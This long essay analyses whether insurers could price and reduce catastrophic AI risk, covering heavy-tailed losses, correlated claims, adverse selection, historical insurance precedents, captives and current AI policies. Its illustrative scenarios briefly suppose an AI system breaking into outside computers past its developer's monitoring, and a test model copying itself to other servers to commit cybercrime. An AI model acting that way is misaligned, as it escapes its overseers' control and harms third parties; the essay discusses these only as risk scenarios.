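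The law can change during the policy too. Insurers that covered factories in the 1950s and 1960s paid for asbestos injuries decades later, after mass lawsuits they hadn't allowed for in their premiums. Victims of a sudden AI catastrophe would probably sue much sooner, but there is almost no relevant case law on how much a court would make the developer pay. An underwriter who estimated the chance of an accident exactly could still be wrong about the size of the claim by a factor of two.

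### Losses with heavy tails

The heights of adults have a thin tail, since nobody is ten times taller than average. Losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, which means that an event far larger than any before it is rare but not absurdly so. A common way to describe such a tail is:

P(loss > x) = 10% × ($100 million / x)^a

In this invented case, there is a 10% chance each year of a loss above $100 million, and a controls how quickly larger losses become rarer. The formula gives the following chances of a loss above $20 billion:

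| Value of a | Yearly chance of a loss above $20 billion |
|---|---|
| **0.7** | About 1 in 400 |
| **1** | 1 in 2,000 |
| **1.5** | About 1 in 28,000 |

In all three versions, an accident above $100 million happens once per decade on average, so ten years of records would hardly help an insurer tell them apart. But the chance of an accident large enough to exhaust the policy differs between them by a factor of about 70.

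The underwriter at least doesn't have to know how far losses could exceed the $20 billion limit, because the insurer pays nothing above it.

### One model behind many claims

Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer sells $20 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms that use the same model, and each firm has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $200 million a year, and about $380 million in the worst year out of 200.

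Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in the shared model that would hit all 1,000 firms at once. The expected claims are still $200 million, but about once in 1,000 years the insurer would owe $20 billion. Holding enough capital to cover that year would cost $1.6 billion annually. Each client's share of the expected claims is $200,000 and its share of the extra capital cost is $1.6 million, so even a small amount of correlation can account for most of the price.

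Correlated losses from AI are especially hard to diversify. A hurricane strikes one coast, so an insurer can balance policies in Florida against policies in Japan, but a developer can send a faulty update to customers in every country on the same day. CSIS argues that such an event would resemble terrorism or a pandemic more than ordinary accidents. An insurer that covered both the developer and its customers could have to pay on all the policies at once. It may not know how many of its policies are exposed, because most AI risk currently falls under older cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI.

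Actuaries have mathematical tools for losses that occur together, but they lack the data to apply them to extreme AI losses. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, which models software companies that sell AI with capped usage, finds no historical data for estimating how often these losses coincide and suggests using cloud outages and software supply chain failures as substitutes. These are sensible places to start, but a cloud outage stops a service, whereas a faulty AI agent might keep working and do more damage every hour.

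### Who buys the policy and who sells it

Suppose one developer has a 0.5% chance of the $20 billion accident and another has a 2% chance. Each knows its own risk, but the insurer can't tell them apart. Ignoring expenses and capital, the insurer would have to charge each developer $250 million, the average of their expected losses. The safer developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it may decide to insure itself. The insurer is then left with the riskier developer and has to raise the price to $400 million. Economists call this adverse selection. Adding the cost of capital to the price gives the safer developer another reason to leave.

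*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who influence corporate insurance purchases in six countries. Firms that used generative AI more often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, wanted insurance more. This may be a sign of adverse selection, but a careful firm might also want insurance after a bad experience. The survey asked about interest in buying cover, not about actual policies, and it covered firms that use AI, not the few that develop the most advanced models.

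Competition between insurers can instead push the price below the expected loss. Suppose a policy has an expected loss of $200 million, and several insurers each estimate that figure. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $400 million, so the estimates are right on average. If each insurer charges its own estimate, the developer buys the cheapest policy. The lowest price averages about $133 million with two insurers, $67 million with five, and $36 million with ten. The business goes to whichever insurer underestimated the danger most, which economists call the winner's curse.

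An experienced underwriter allows for this by quoting more than her own estimate, especially when the risk is uncertain and she has many rivals. If she adds too little, her company gets the policy and loses money on it, and if she adds too much, it doesn't get the policy.

The winner's curse is probably weaker for very large policies. No single insurer would take on a $20 billion policy alone, so the developer would need dozens of insurers, including some that thought the risk was high. If there were barely enough insurers, the most pessimistic one the developer needed would have a lot of influence over the price. A $50 million policy could therefore be too cheap while a $20 billion policy for the same developer was too expensive.

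### The Geneva Association's test

Insurance economists often judge new risks against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers.

| Berliner's criterion | What the assessment found for generative AI |
|---|---|
| **Randomness of losses** | Hard to judge without systematic checks of what the systems produce |
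| **Maximum possible loss** | Bad or malicious code could cause massive disruption across many firms |
| **Average loss** | Potentially high, for example after a large regulatory fine |
| **Frequency of losses** | Too little data at present, though enough claims should come in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry** | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how clients manage them |
| **Adequate premiums** | Uncertainty may push prices beyond what smaller firms can afford |
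| **Acceptable limits** | Insurers may hesitate to offer large amounts of cover |
| **Public policy** | Policymakers may object to insuring some harmful or biased content |
| **Legal permissibility** | Changing law on copyright, liability and AI makes it hard to define what a policy covers |

Jia and colleagues rate the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. They call these ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They also find that older, narrower AI systems, such as those that classify data or make predictions, do relatively well on the same test.

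The assessment covers businesses that use generative AI, so it applies only partly to developers that might cause a catastrophe. The frequency problem is worse for catastrophes, because chatbot errors will soon produce plenty of claims, while $20 billion accidents will hopefully never do so. Information asymmetry may be easier to reduce, because an insurer could spend months examining each of a handful of developers, but not each of thousands of ordinary businesses.

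A risk can fail an insurability criterion and still be insurable. If the maximum possible loss is too large, for example, an insurer can cap its own exposure with a policy limit. Trout, citing a later article by Berliner, adds that insurability depends heavily on how much risk insurers want to take. Jia and colleagues themselves urge insurers to start with scenario models and trial products instead of waiting for perfect data. Their sponsor's members would profit if the new market succeeded, but would lose money if they priced it badly.

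### What happened with pandemics

Trout compares how different kinds of insurers coped with COVID-19. Life insurers had long included pandemics in their models, using records of past epidemics and simulations of how diseases spread. European capital rules also required them to hold money in case of a pandemic. COVID-19 caused more deaths than usual, but life insurers had charged for that possibility and came through fairly well.

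Business interruption insurers, which replace income when a company has to close, took heavy losses from long lockdowns and subsequent supply problems that they hadn't foreseen. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them because the wording was unclear. This cover then became scarcer or more expensive. Cyber insurers also had to raise their prices after criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work.

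Business interruption insurers had not priced the risk of the pandemic, but life insurers had. Life insurance was easier to price because a death claim pays a fixed amount and insurers have centuries of mortality records. Business interruption losses depended on what governments ordered people to do. An AI catastrophe would probably be more like business interruption, because the damage would depend on how customers and governments reacted as well as on what the system did.

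### What happened with terrorism

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies and charged nothing extra for it. They had barely reacted to earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion, making the attacks the most expensive event in the history of insurance up to then.

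After the September 11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers had lost much of their capital. They quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and also cut back some unrelated cover. O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues say the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

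That increase must have reflected more than a new estimate of how likely an attack was, because the old price had included almost nothing for terrorism and capital had become scarce. In the $20 billion example, if investors began to demand an extra return of 16% instead of 8%, the premium would rise by $1.6 billion even if the risk stayed the same. A developer would face that increase just after a disaster and could do little to avoid it by being more careful.

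Governments had to step in before insurers would widely offer terrorism cover again. Specialist companies now sell models of terrorism risk, and there is evidence that premiums vary, at least between industries. Underwriters reportedly have little confidence in the models but consider them better than nothing.

Trout concludes from these cases, and from nuclear and cyber insurance, that insurers price "known unknowns" fairly well but fail with "unknown unknowns", the dangers that never occurred to them. On this view, insurers should be able to handle AI risk, since people already talk constantly about AI catastrophes. But known and unknown unknowns are easier to tell apart in hindsight. Insurers knew that terrorists attacked buildings but missed how large an attack could be. They also knew that pandemics happened, but some missed what one would do to restaurants. An insurer could have a long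 list of AI disasters and still be wrong about the size of the one that happens, or about which of its policies would cover it.

Profitable years are weak evidence that an insurer has priced a catastrophe correctly. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that none will happen in 20 years, in which case the insurer will look successful even if it charged far too little.

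### Pricing without past claims

Insurers don't always need past claims to price a risk. For earthquakes and hurricanes, they model how the damage happens, and Trout expects the same approach to work for other rare risks if enough money is at stake. Trout and colleagues would use safety test results in place of claims data, much as some cyber insurers use results from simulated break-ins. Jia and colleagues also favour simulation, which they say regulators encourage.

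Such a model might divide the $20 billion accident into three steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance in a given year that a system tries to break into outside computers, a 25% chance that the developer's monitoring misses the attempt, and a 20% chance that the attack then does $20 billion of damage. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of the accident that year. An underwriter can test the first two steps by giving the system chances to misbehave and checking what the monitors catch. For the third, she can ask security experts and simulate how an attack would spread.

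The errors in these figures also multiply. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 27%. Better testing of one step narrows the range, but the estimate still depends on the least certain step, which is likely to be the one nobody can test safely.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If better monitoring halves the chance that the developer misses a break-in, it also halves the final figure, whatever the other two figures are. The insurer can therefore reward monitoring without knowing exactly how dangerous the system is, but it may get the size of the reward wrong. If the true chance is 1% and the insurer thinks it is 0.1%, it will offer a $10 million discount for a precaution that saves $100 million.

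Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a system passes 10,000 trials without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it could fail 300 times if it did the same task a million times. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association's report, says there is no established way to certify AI systems. He thinks it is extremely difficult to anticipate every possible accident with general-purpose models because they respond to so many kinds of request.

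Estimates from tests and models still have some value. A developer has to decide whether to release its system, and an insurer whether to cover it, even without good data. An explicit estimate at least shows which assumptions matter most. Insurers have also done well with this kind of estimate for nuclear power, where they had very few accidents to learn from.

### Whether the developer can do better

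The developer has no history of $20 billion accidents either, so it can't observe extreme losses any better than an insurer can. It also may not know what its own next model will be able to do. In the three-step model, though, its inside knowledge gives it a clear advantage in the first two steps, and it can run new experiments immediately. Trout accepts that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry.

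A developer that estimates its own risk also avoids some problems insurers face. It doesn't have to guess whether a client is hiding something, and it won't end up with the risk because it made the lowest bid. But an overconfident founder can underestimate the danger as badly as an insurer that wins the bidding.

The insurer is likely to be better at the third step. It knows what it costs when a hospital loses its computers or a port has to close, and it has handled claims from many clients at once. If it covers several developers, it may also learn of a failure at one that helps it judge another. A developer's engineers might be able to explain exactly how their system could escape but still misjudge the damage by a factor of ten.

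The insurer and the developer would therefore probably make a better estimate together than either would alone. But the developer would have to show the insurer its worst test results, and it has a reason to withhold them if they would raise its premium.

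## Whether insurers are rewarded for pricing the risk correctly

An insurer that charges $100 million a year for a policy with $200 million in expected annual claims will lose $100 million a year on average. If it charges $400 million, it will probably lose the client to a cheaper competitor. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that because of these two pressures, insurers earn money by pricing risk accurately.

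He compares insurers with auditors. Several recent American bills would have private organizations certify that AI developers meet safety standards, with each developer choosing and paying its own certifier. Credit-rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for the most favourable rating. Leniency can help both auditors and insurers keep clients, but if the system causes a disaster, the auditor risks only its reputation and licence, while the insurer has to pay the claim. The insurer also gets no share of the profits from an early release, so it has less reason to overlook the danger.

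The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* describes the pressure on insurers to be accurate as relentless. Insurers that predict claims better than their competitors prosper. Those that react slowly end up with too many underpriced policies and must correct their prices or disappear. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue write in a Cato Institute article that government regulators face no such test, since nobody pays them for performance.

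If a car insurer covers 100,000 drivers and 5% of them make a claim each year, it should expect about 5,000 claims, give or take 140. An insurer that had planned for 4,500 would discover its mistake within a year. But an insurer that covers three AI developers against a catastrophe could be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten and not find out for decades.

### Profits before the first claim

Suppose an insurer sells our developer a $20 billion policy for $100 million a year. The chance of a full claim is 1% a year, so the premium is half the expected loss. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a claim, in which case the insurer will have collected $1 billion and its underwriters will have earned ten years of bonuses. A rival that correctly asked for at least $200 million a year will have sold nothing, and it won't be able to prove that its price was right.

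Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice on purpose, to win customers and collect claims data sooner than their competitors. Underpricing can be a sensible investment when claims are small and frequent, but not when the first claim could ruin the insurer.

Limited liability makes underpricing more attractive. Suppose the insurer selling the $20 billion policy has only $5 billion of capital. A full claim would bankrupt it, but its shareholders would lose only the $5 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. They would make money on average from a $100 million premium, although the expected claims are $200 million. A competitor with enough capital to pay the whole claim couldn't match that price without losing money on average. The developer would therefore get its cheapest quote from the insurer least able to pay. It might accept that quote if the law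 required only that it hold a policy.

Regulators try to prevent this with capital rules, but an insurer that convinces its regulator the danger is small can hold less capital as well as charge a lower price.

Trout thinks solvency rules nevertheless make insurers more careful than ordinary companies. Regulators intervene more as an insurer's capital falls, and can eventually take control of the business. Managers who want to avoid this have reason to worry even about large losses that would not bankrupt the company. Rating agencies such as AM Best also grade insurers' financial strength, and clients may avoid a company with a poor grade.

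These pressures matter more to an insurer with other business to lose. A large insurer with a profitable home and car insurance business would put all of it at risk by underpricing one AI policy. A small specialist with $500 million of capital and no other business has much less to lose. Yet Trout finds that specialists are usually better at reducing their clients' risks because they know the industry, so the insurer best able to inspect an AI developer may also be the one with the least capital at stake.

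Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can price the risk of a rare disaster accurately. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that there would be one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, or about one every four years across 100 reactors. Trout says this turned out to be roughly right, whereas the latest government report then estimated one for every 20,000 years of operation. But American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some legally required cover, so no competitor could take its clients by assuming that reactors were safer. Its record is therefore weak evidence that insurers in a competitive market would price risk as accurately.

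Even an honest insurer with plenty of capital has no financial reason to estimate losses above its policy limit. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect extreme risks, because insurers couldn't pay those damages either. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and leave the most extreme risks to the government.

### Cheaper ways to avoid a claim

An insurer can also avoid claims by refusing the risk. *The coverage gap* quotes an exclusion proposed by the American insurer W.R. Berkley that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely contain it. A lawyer can draft such a clause in a few days, whereas a team to study AI accidents might cost $20 million a year, and the insurer could still decide not to sell the cover. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more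 than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

An exclusion leaves the risk with the client, so a company that can pay for its accidents gets back its full incentive to prevent them. The insurer may also push the client to reduce the risk. Before the year 2000, insurers excluded losses from computers that couldn't handle the new date, but they also pressed clients to fix the problem. An exclusion adds no incentive for a company that can't pay for the damage it might do.

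When an insurer pays to make a client safer, competitors can undercut it at the next yearly renewal. Suppose a research programme would cost an insurer $150 million and cut the expected claims on one policy by $100 million a year for ten years. The insurer would save $100 million before the first renewal and very little afterwards, so it wouldn't fund the programme, even though it would be worth $1 billion to the people an accident could hurt. The client might even decide that it no longer needs insurance.

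Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance showing that monopolies invest more in preventing losses because they keep more of the savings. But negligence law could discourage a monopoly from funding better safety methods, because courts tend to judge a company by the usual practice in its industry. If the insurer paid for a much better way of containing AI systems, that method could become the new standard, and any client that failed to adopt it would be easier to sue. The insurer might therefore prefer to bring every client up to today's standard without raising it.

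A liability insurer can also gain more from spending on good lawyers than from spending on safety. Trout describes employers' insurers that coach their clients more on how to avoid being sued than on how to treat their staff properly. He thinks strict liability would reduce this problem, because an insurer gains less from hiding evidence of carelessness when its client has to pay whether or not it was careless.

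### When the firm that sets the price doesn't pay the claim

An AI insurance start-up rarely has enough capital to pay large claims. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring such a start-up, say the usual solution is to become a managing general agent. The agent sets the prices and often sells the policies, while a larger insurer or reinsurer provides the capital and pays any claims.

This weakens Weil's contrast between insurers and auditors. Suppose an agent earns 15% of the premium on a $300 million policy and estimates that the premium should be $24 million. If the developer accepts, the agent earns $3.6 million. If the developer threatens to go elsewhere, the agent can cut the premium to $18 million and still earn $2.7 million, whereas it earns nothing if it loses the sale. Someone else would pay any claim on the policy, so the agent has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor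 whom the developer pays.

The company providing the capital can tie the agent's pay to claims, but this is hard to do for rare losses. Suppose the agent gets a bonus if three years pass without a claim. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1%, the agent has a 97% chance of collecting the bonus. If the yearly chance is really 4%, the agent still has an 88% chance, so underestimating the danger fourfold reduces its expected bonus only slightly. Making the agent pay 5% of any claim would give it a stronger reason to estimate the risk accurately, but that would be $15 million on this policy, and a young company may not have it.

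The capital provider therefore has to check the agent's work. It has good reason to, and it can refuse to back more policies if it doesn't like what it finds. Flo and Rudolf's experience suggests that reinsurers are cautious. The two didn't find a reinsurer willing to work with them, and they report that new insurance start-ups normally take between six months and two years to find one. But they found that the industry treats past claims as by far the best evidence. A reinsurer that relies on past claims can check an agent's prices for chatbot errors after a few years, but not its prices for catastrophes.

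Trout names the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as start-ups that help insurers price AI risk and offer dedicated cover. He doesn't say which of them are managing general agents or how much of their pay depends on later claims, which anyone relying on their prices would need to know.

Start-ups like these may at least understand AI better than ordinary insurers do. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer buildings in Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC. Dattani is on the board of METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and was previously its chief operating officer. Kvist used to work at Anthropic and is on the board of the Center for AI Safety. People with that background could probably ask a developer harder questions than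 a generalist underwriter could, but they also need developers and AI companies as customers.

### What car and fire insurers achieved

Legal scholars use the term "regulation thesis" for the belief that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard. Abraham and Schwarcz, whom Trout presents as its leading sceptics, don't count deductibles as a tool that insurers use to make clients careful, because they see a deductible as the part of the loss that the client hasn't insured.

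Supporters often point to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, American car insurers' crash-rating body. Car insurers also worked on headlight design and persuaded the government to require airbags. Trout says these efforts contributed to a 90% fall in American deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. But roads, medicine and traffic law also changed greatly over that period, and he doesn't separate out the insurers' share.

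The institute's influence on manufacturers is also indirect. American car insurers mostly cover drivers, who can choose a car with a better rating. The closest equivalent in AI would be for insurers of hospitals and banks to rate the models their clients use. Developers whose models scored badly would then lose customers. This could make products more reliable, but customers would have less reason to care whether a model endangered strangers while its developer was still testing it.

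Trout cites a more direct test of whether insurers change behaviour. In a recent American study, drivers who agreed to let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring began. This is good evidence that people take more care when an insurer can observe them and rewards them for it. But Trout also cites a 2004 study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. The results seem to differ because of what the insurer could observe.

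The other commonly cited example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 when fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers paid for the buildings that burned down. The laboratory's mark now appears on billions of products. Weil argues that it earned its authority while it answered to the insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. He doesn't think it would work for AI, because much of the danger falls on people other than the buyers.

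The history supports his view that people who pay for accidents want honest tests, but we can't tell from it how many fires the laboratory prevented. Fires were also frequent enough for insurers to learn whether the tests worked, but AI catastrophes would not be.

Pollution insurance is a closer comparison for catastrophic AI accidents. Trout finds that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance against larger accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm overall. People in the industry told him that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones, which fits this pattern. An insurer has good reason to send engineers to inspect a client that could cost it $500 million. The comparison is still limited, because a leaking tank does much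 less damage than a $20 billion AI accident and, unlike AI systems, tanks don't change every few months.

Who owns the insurer also seems to matter. Trout reports that nearly all of the most prominent cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals, which their policyholders own. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective. But a mutual of AI developers would be only partly an outside insurer. Much of the best evidence for regulation by insurance therefore doesn't show that an outside insurer owned by shareholders would regulate well.

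### What cyber insurers checked

Insurance against hacking is the closest comparison for AI, and it began with similar hopes. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the market. Schwarcz and Wolff write that officials expected insurers to study their claims, find out which defences worked, and give discounts to clients that used them. Because insurers rewrite their policies every year, they also seemed better able than the government to keep up with hackers.

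In practice, insurers sent questionnaires asking whether a company encrypted its data, had a plan for responding to an attack, installed software updates regularly, and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could honestly answer yes to every question and still be easy to attack, because it might have set up its encryption badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts.

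Competition discouraged insurers from examining risks closely, although it was supposed to reward accuracy. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that clients and brokers pressed for quick, unintrusive assessments. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the client to one that didn't.

Insurers also learned little from the claims they paid. After an attack, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Victims may be able to use a written record of missing safeguards in court, so the lawyers sometimes prefer that investigators not record or share what they find. Trout, who is otherwise more hopeful, agrees, and says lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. Withholding the findings lowers the insurer's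 legal costs but makes the next attack harder to prevent.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance did little to strengthen policyholders' security. They point to the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' data and demanded payment. Insurers hadn't expected the surge, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the overall risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. He blames the bad results of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic. The pandemic probably explains part of the surge in claims, but it can't explain all of it if claims were already rising in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say.

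This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because insurers can make money without rewarding careful clients. Cyber insurers' profits therefore show only that they can protect their own capital, not that anyone's computers became safer.

The best evidence that cyber insurers changed their clients' behaviour is the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with helping to make it standard. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring it and software that detects attacks on individual computers. He says they have also begun to scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, with help from start-ups and the large cloud companies.

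Insurers mainly spread these protections by refusing to cover companies without them. An insurer can require a precaution once it knows the precaution is worth having, but to set a discount it must also know how much the precaution is worth. AI insurers could therefore require precautions long before they can price the risk well. But Schwarcz and Wolff warn that cyber insurers often lacked good evidence about which protections worked best, and think experts agree even less about how to make AI safe.

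Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that requiring companies to disclose AI risks and accidents could help insurers price and manage a wider range of risks. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory incident reports, and they don't expect insurers to collect the information themselves.

### Whether an outsider can inspect AI development

An insurer can check whether a hospital has a doctor review every scan that an AI system reads, but it will find it much harder to judge whether a new training method might teach a model to deceive its makers. Flo and Rudolf considered the leading developers poor customers for insurance partly for this reason. These developers know far more about the risk than any insurer, and most are large enough not to need the cover. Insurers might therefore have little influence on the few companies that build the most powerful systems,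 even if they do useful work with companies that use AI.

Weil answers that an insurer can hire the same specialists as anyone else or pay an independent firm to do the tests. He would base premiums on what an outsider can observe before an accident, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer plans to release the model. If the evidence is unclear, the insurer would charge more. He calls this extra charge a tax on opacity, because a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer see more.

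Charging a higher premium for secrecy will persuade a developer to open its laboratory to the insurer only if the developer has to buy insurance and the extra premium exceeds what secrecy is worth to it. If opening the laboratory would save a developer $50 million in premiums but might reveal a method worth $500 million to a rival, the developer will pay the $50 million. An insurer that also covers the rival will find it harder to convince the developer that its secrets are safe.

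Trout is more optimistic, observing that AI systems are easier to test than nuclear reactors. Testers can repeatedly try to make a model misbehave, but they can't cause a meltdown as an experiment. This helps most with finished models, since a developer may have run a dangerous system internally for weeks before giving it to an outside tester.

Weil would deal with this through a policy that covers the developer's whole business and has the insurer reassess the risk whenever the developer begins a major new training run, releases a model for anyone to download, or finds that a system has abilities beyond those already tested. Insurers that cover workplace injuries, for example, already make a similar adjustment. They charge an employer according to its estimated payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. Payroll is easy to count, but an AI developer would have to report that its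 model was more capable than expected, knowing that the report might raise its premium or delay the model's release.

The insurer could refuse to pay if the developer hid something, which gives the developer a reason to be honest about anything investigators could discover later. This threat is weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. If the insurer successfully refuses to pay, victims may get nothing from the policy.

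The objection is probably right about training methods but too pessimistic about much of the rest. An inspector can check who is able to copy a model, whether a test system can reach the internet, whether anyone monitors the alarms, and how long a shutdown takes, all without understanding how the model works internally. Weil attributes a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. An outside engineer could have looked for both problems beforehand if the developer had given her access and the insurer had known to ask.

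Inspections also carry a legal risk for insurers. Trout notes that courts can hold an insurer liable when it takes on serious safety work for a client and does it badly. An insurer may therefore be safer from lawsuits if it sends a questionnaire instead of engineers. Lawmakers who want close inspections of AI developers may have to shield insurers from some of that liability, but too much protection would remove a reason to inspect carefully.

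### Who checks a captive's price

A captive insurer belongs to the developer, so the engineers can tell it everything without worrying that a rival will find out. This gives it inside knowledge that an outside insurer lacks, but it has much less reason to use that knowledge to set the right price.

Suppose a captive covers our developer for $40 million a year when the expected loss is $400 million. At that price, an outside insurer's shareholders would lose $360 million a year on average. The developer owns the captive, so it saves $360 million in premiums and expects to lose the same amount through the captive. Charging $800 million wouldn't hurt the group either, because the money would stay inside it. The price can still affect how managers behave if the developer charges it to the division that creates the risk. But no outsider loses money when the price is wrong, unless the group can't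 pay the claim.

According to Trout, captives face lighter requirements to file their prices and policy wording than insurers that sell to the public. A regulator still examines a captive's finances under solvency rules, but those rules are meant to ensure that the captive can pay what it has promised. A captive that promises only $100 million can satisfy them while its parent runs a risk of $20 billion.

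Rating agencies also have less influence over captives. An ordinary insurer with a poor rating loses clients, but a captive's only client is the parent company that owns it. Trout expects a captive to take on more risk than outsiders think wise if its parent wants it to, even though its rating would fall.

When the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurers provide an independent check. Suppose the captive keeps the first $1 billion of any loss and pays reinsurers to cover the next $4 billion. The reinsurers will want to know how likely a loss above $1 billion is, and they can refuse the business or demand changes. But they have no reason to check the price of the first $1 billion, and they pay nothing above $5 billion. In a $20 billion accident, neither the captive nor its reinsurers would have priced the last $15 billion of the loss.

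## What insurers and developers do at present

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover was far too small for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI might lose, according to Dey's (2025) summary for Reuters. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

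If our developer had bought the full $300 million of coverage, its insurers would pay 1.5% of the damage in the $20 billion accident and the developer would pay the other $19.7 billion. The safety measure would cut the insurers' expected claims by $3 million a year, so even a fully informed insurer would discount the premium by only about that much. The developer would save another $197 million a year on the losses it kept. A policy this small creates hardly any moral hazard or extra incentive, so in practice the developer is self-insured.

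According to the same report, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed forming a captive insurer. One source said Anthropic was already using some of its own funds to cover possible settlements. The report was about copyright lawsuits, which a company can anticipate years ahead, so it is weak evidence that either developer was preparing for a sudden catastrophe.

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that build AI models. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford to pay if one provider's mistake turns into a systemic, correlated loss.

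### Small policies for a large risk

A year later, the policies on offer were still small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. Insurers that specialize in AI estimated the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in making companies worry, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be many times Munich Re's limit.

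Two of the start-ups, AIUC and Testudo, have ties to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large or unusual risks. S&P Global describes a recent Testudo product that protects companies when their generative AI system causes harm. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much.

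If he is right, insurers, not developers, are causing the shortage. But he doesn't say what price developers would accept. Insurers quoted Trout 6% to 10% of the limit for much smaller policies. At those rates, $5 billion of cover would cost $300 million to $500 million a year, and a developer that wanted the policy at $50 million might well refuse it at $500 million.

Developers may also want a policy for reasons unrelated to the size of the payout. The *Journal* reports that specialist cover helps the largest AI companies reassure regulators and investors. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to take some of it. Underwriters often run simulations to measure how often a system makes errors, so the client also gets a kind of audit.

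The premium restricts how thorough that audit can be. An insurer that charges 6% to 10% of the coverage limit collects $3 million to $5 million a year on a $50 million policy, and it also has to pay claims, commissions and investors from that money. The remainder might fund a round of tests on a finished model, but not a team of engineers working inside the developer's laboratory for months.

The wording of AI policies can also exclude catastrophic accidents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover a model only if the client has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain. In Trout's example of a catastrophe, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. The developer may not have declared the model yet, and cybercrime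 wouldn't be its declared purpose. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model works, so an insurer could try to use the black-box exclusion against almost any developer.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale is the fullest public statement by a developer about its insurance. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, the National Law Review reports. In its summary of risks, the company wrote that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient," as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

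Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks when they go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list was still unusually long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing had about 80 pages of risks out of 261, compared with about 38 out of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

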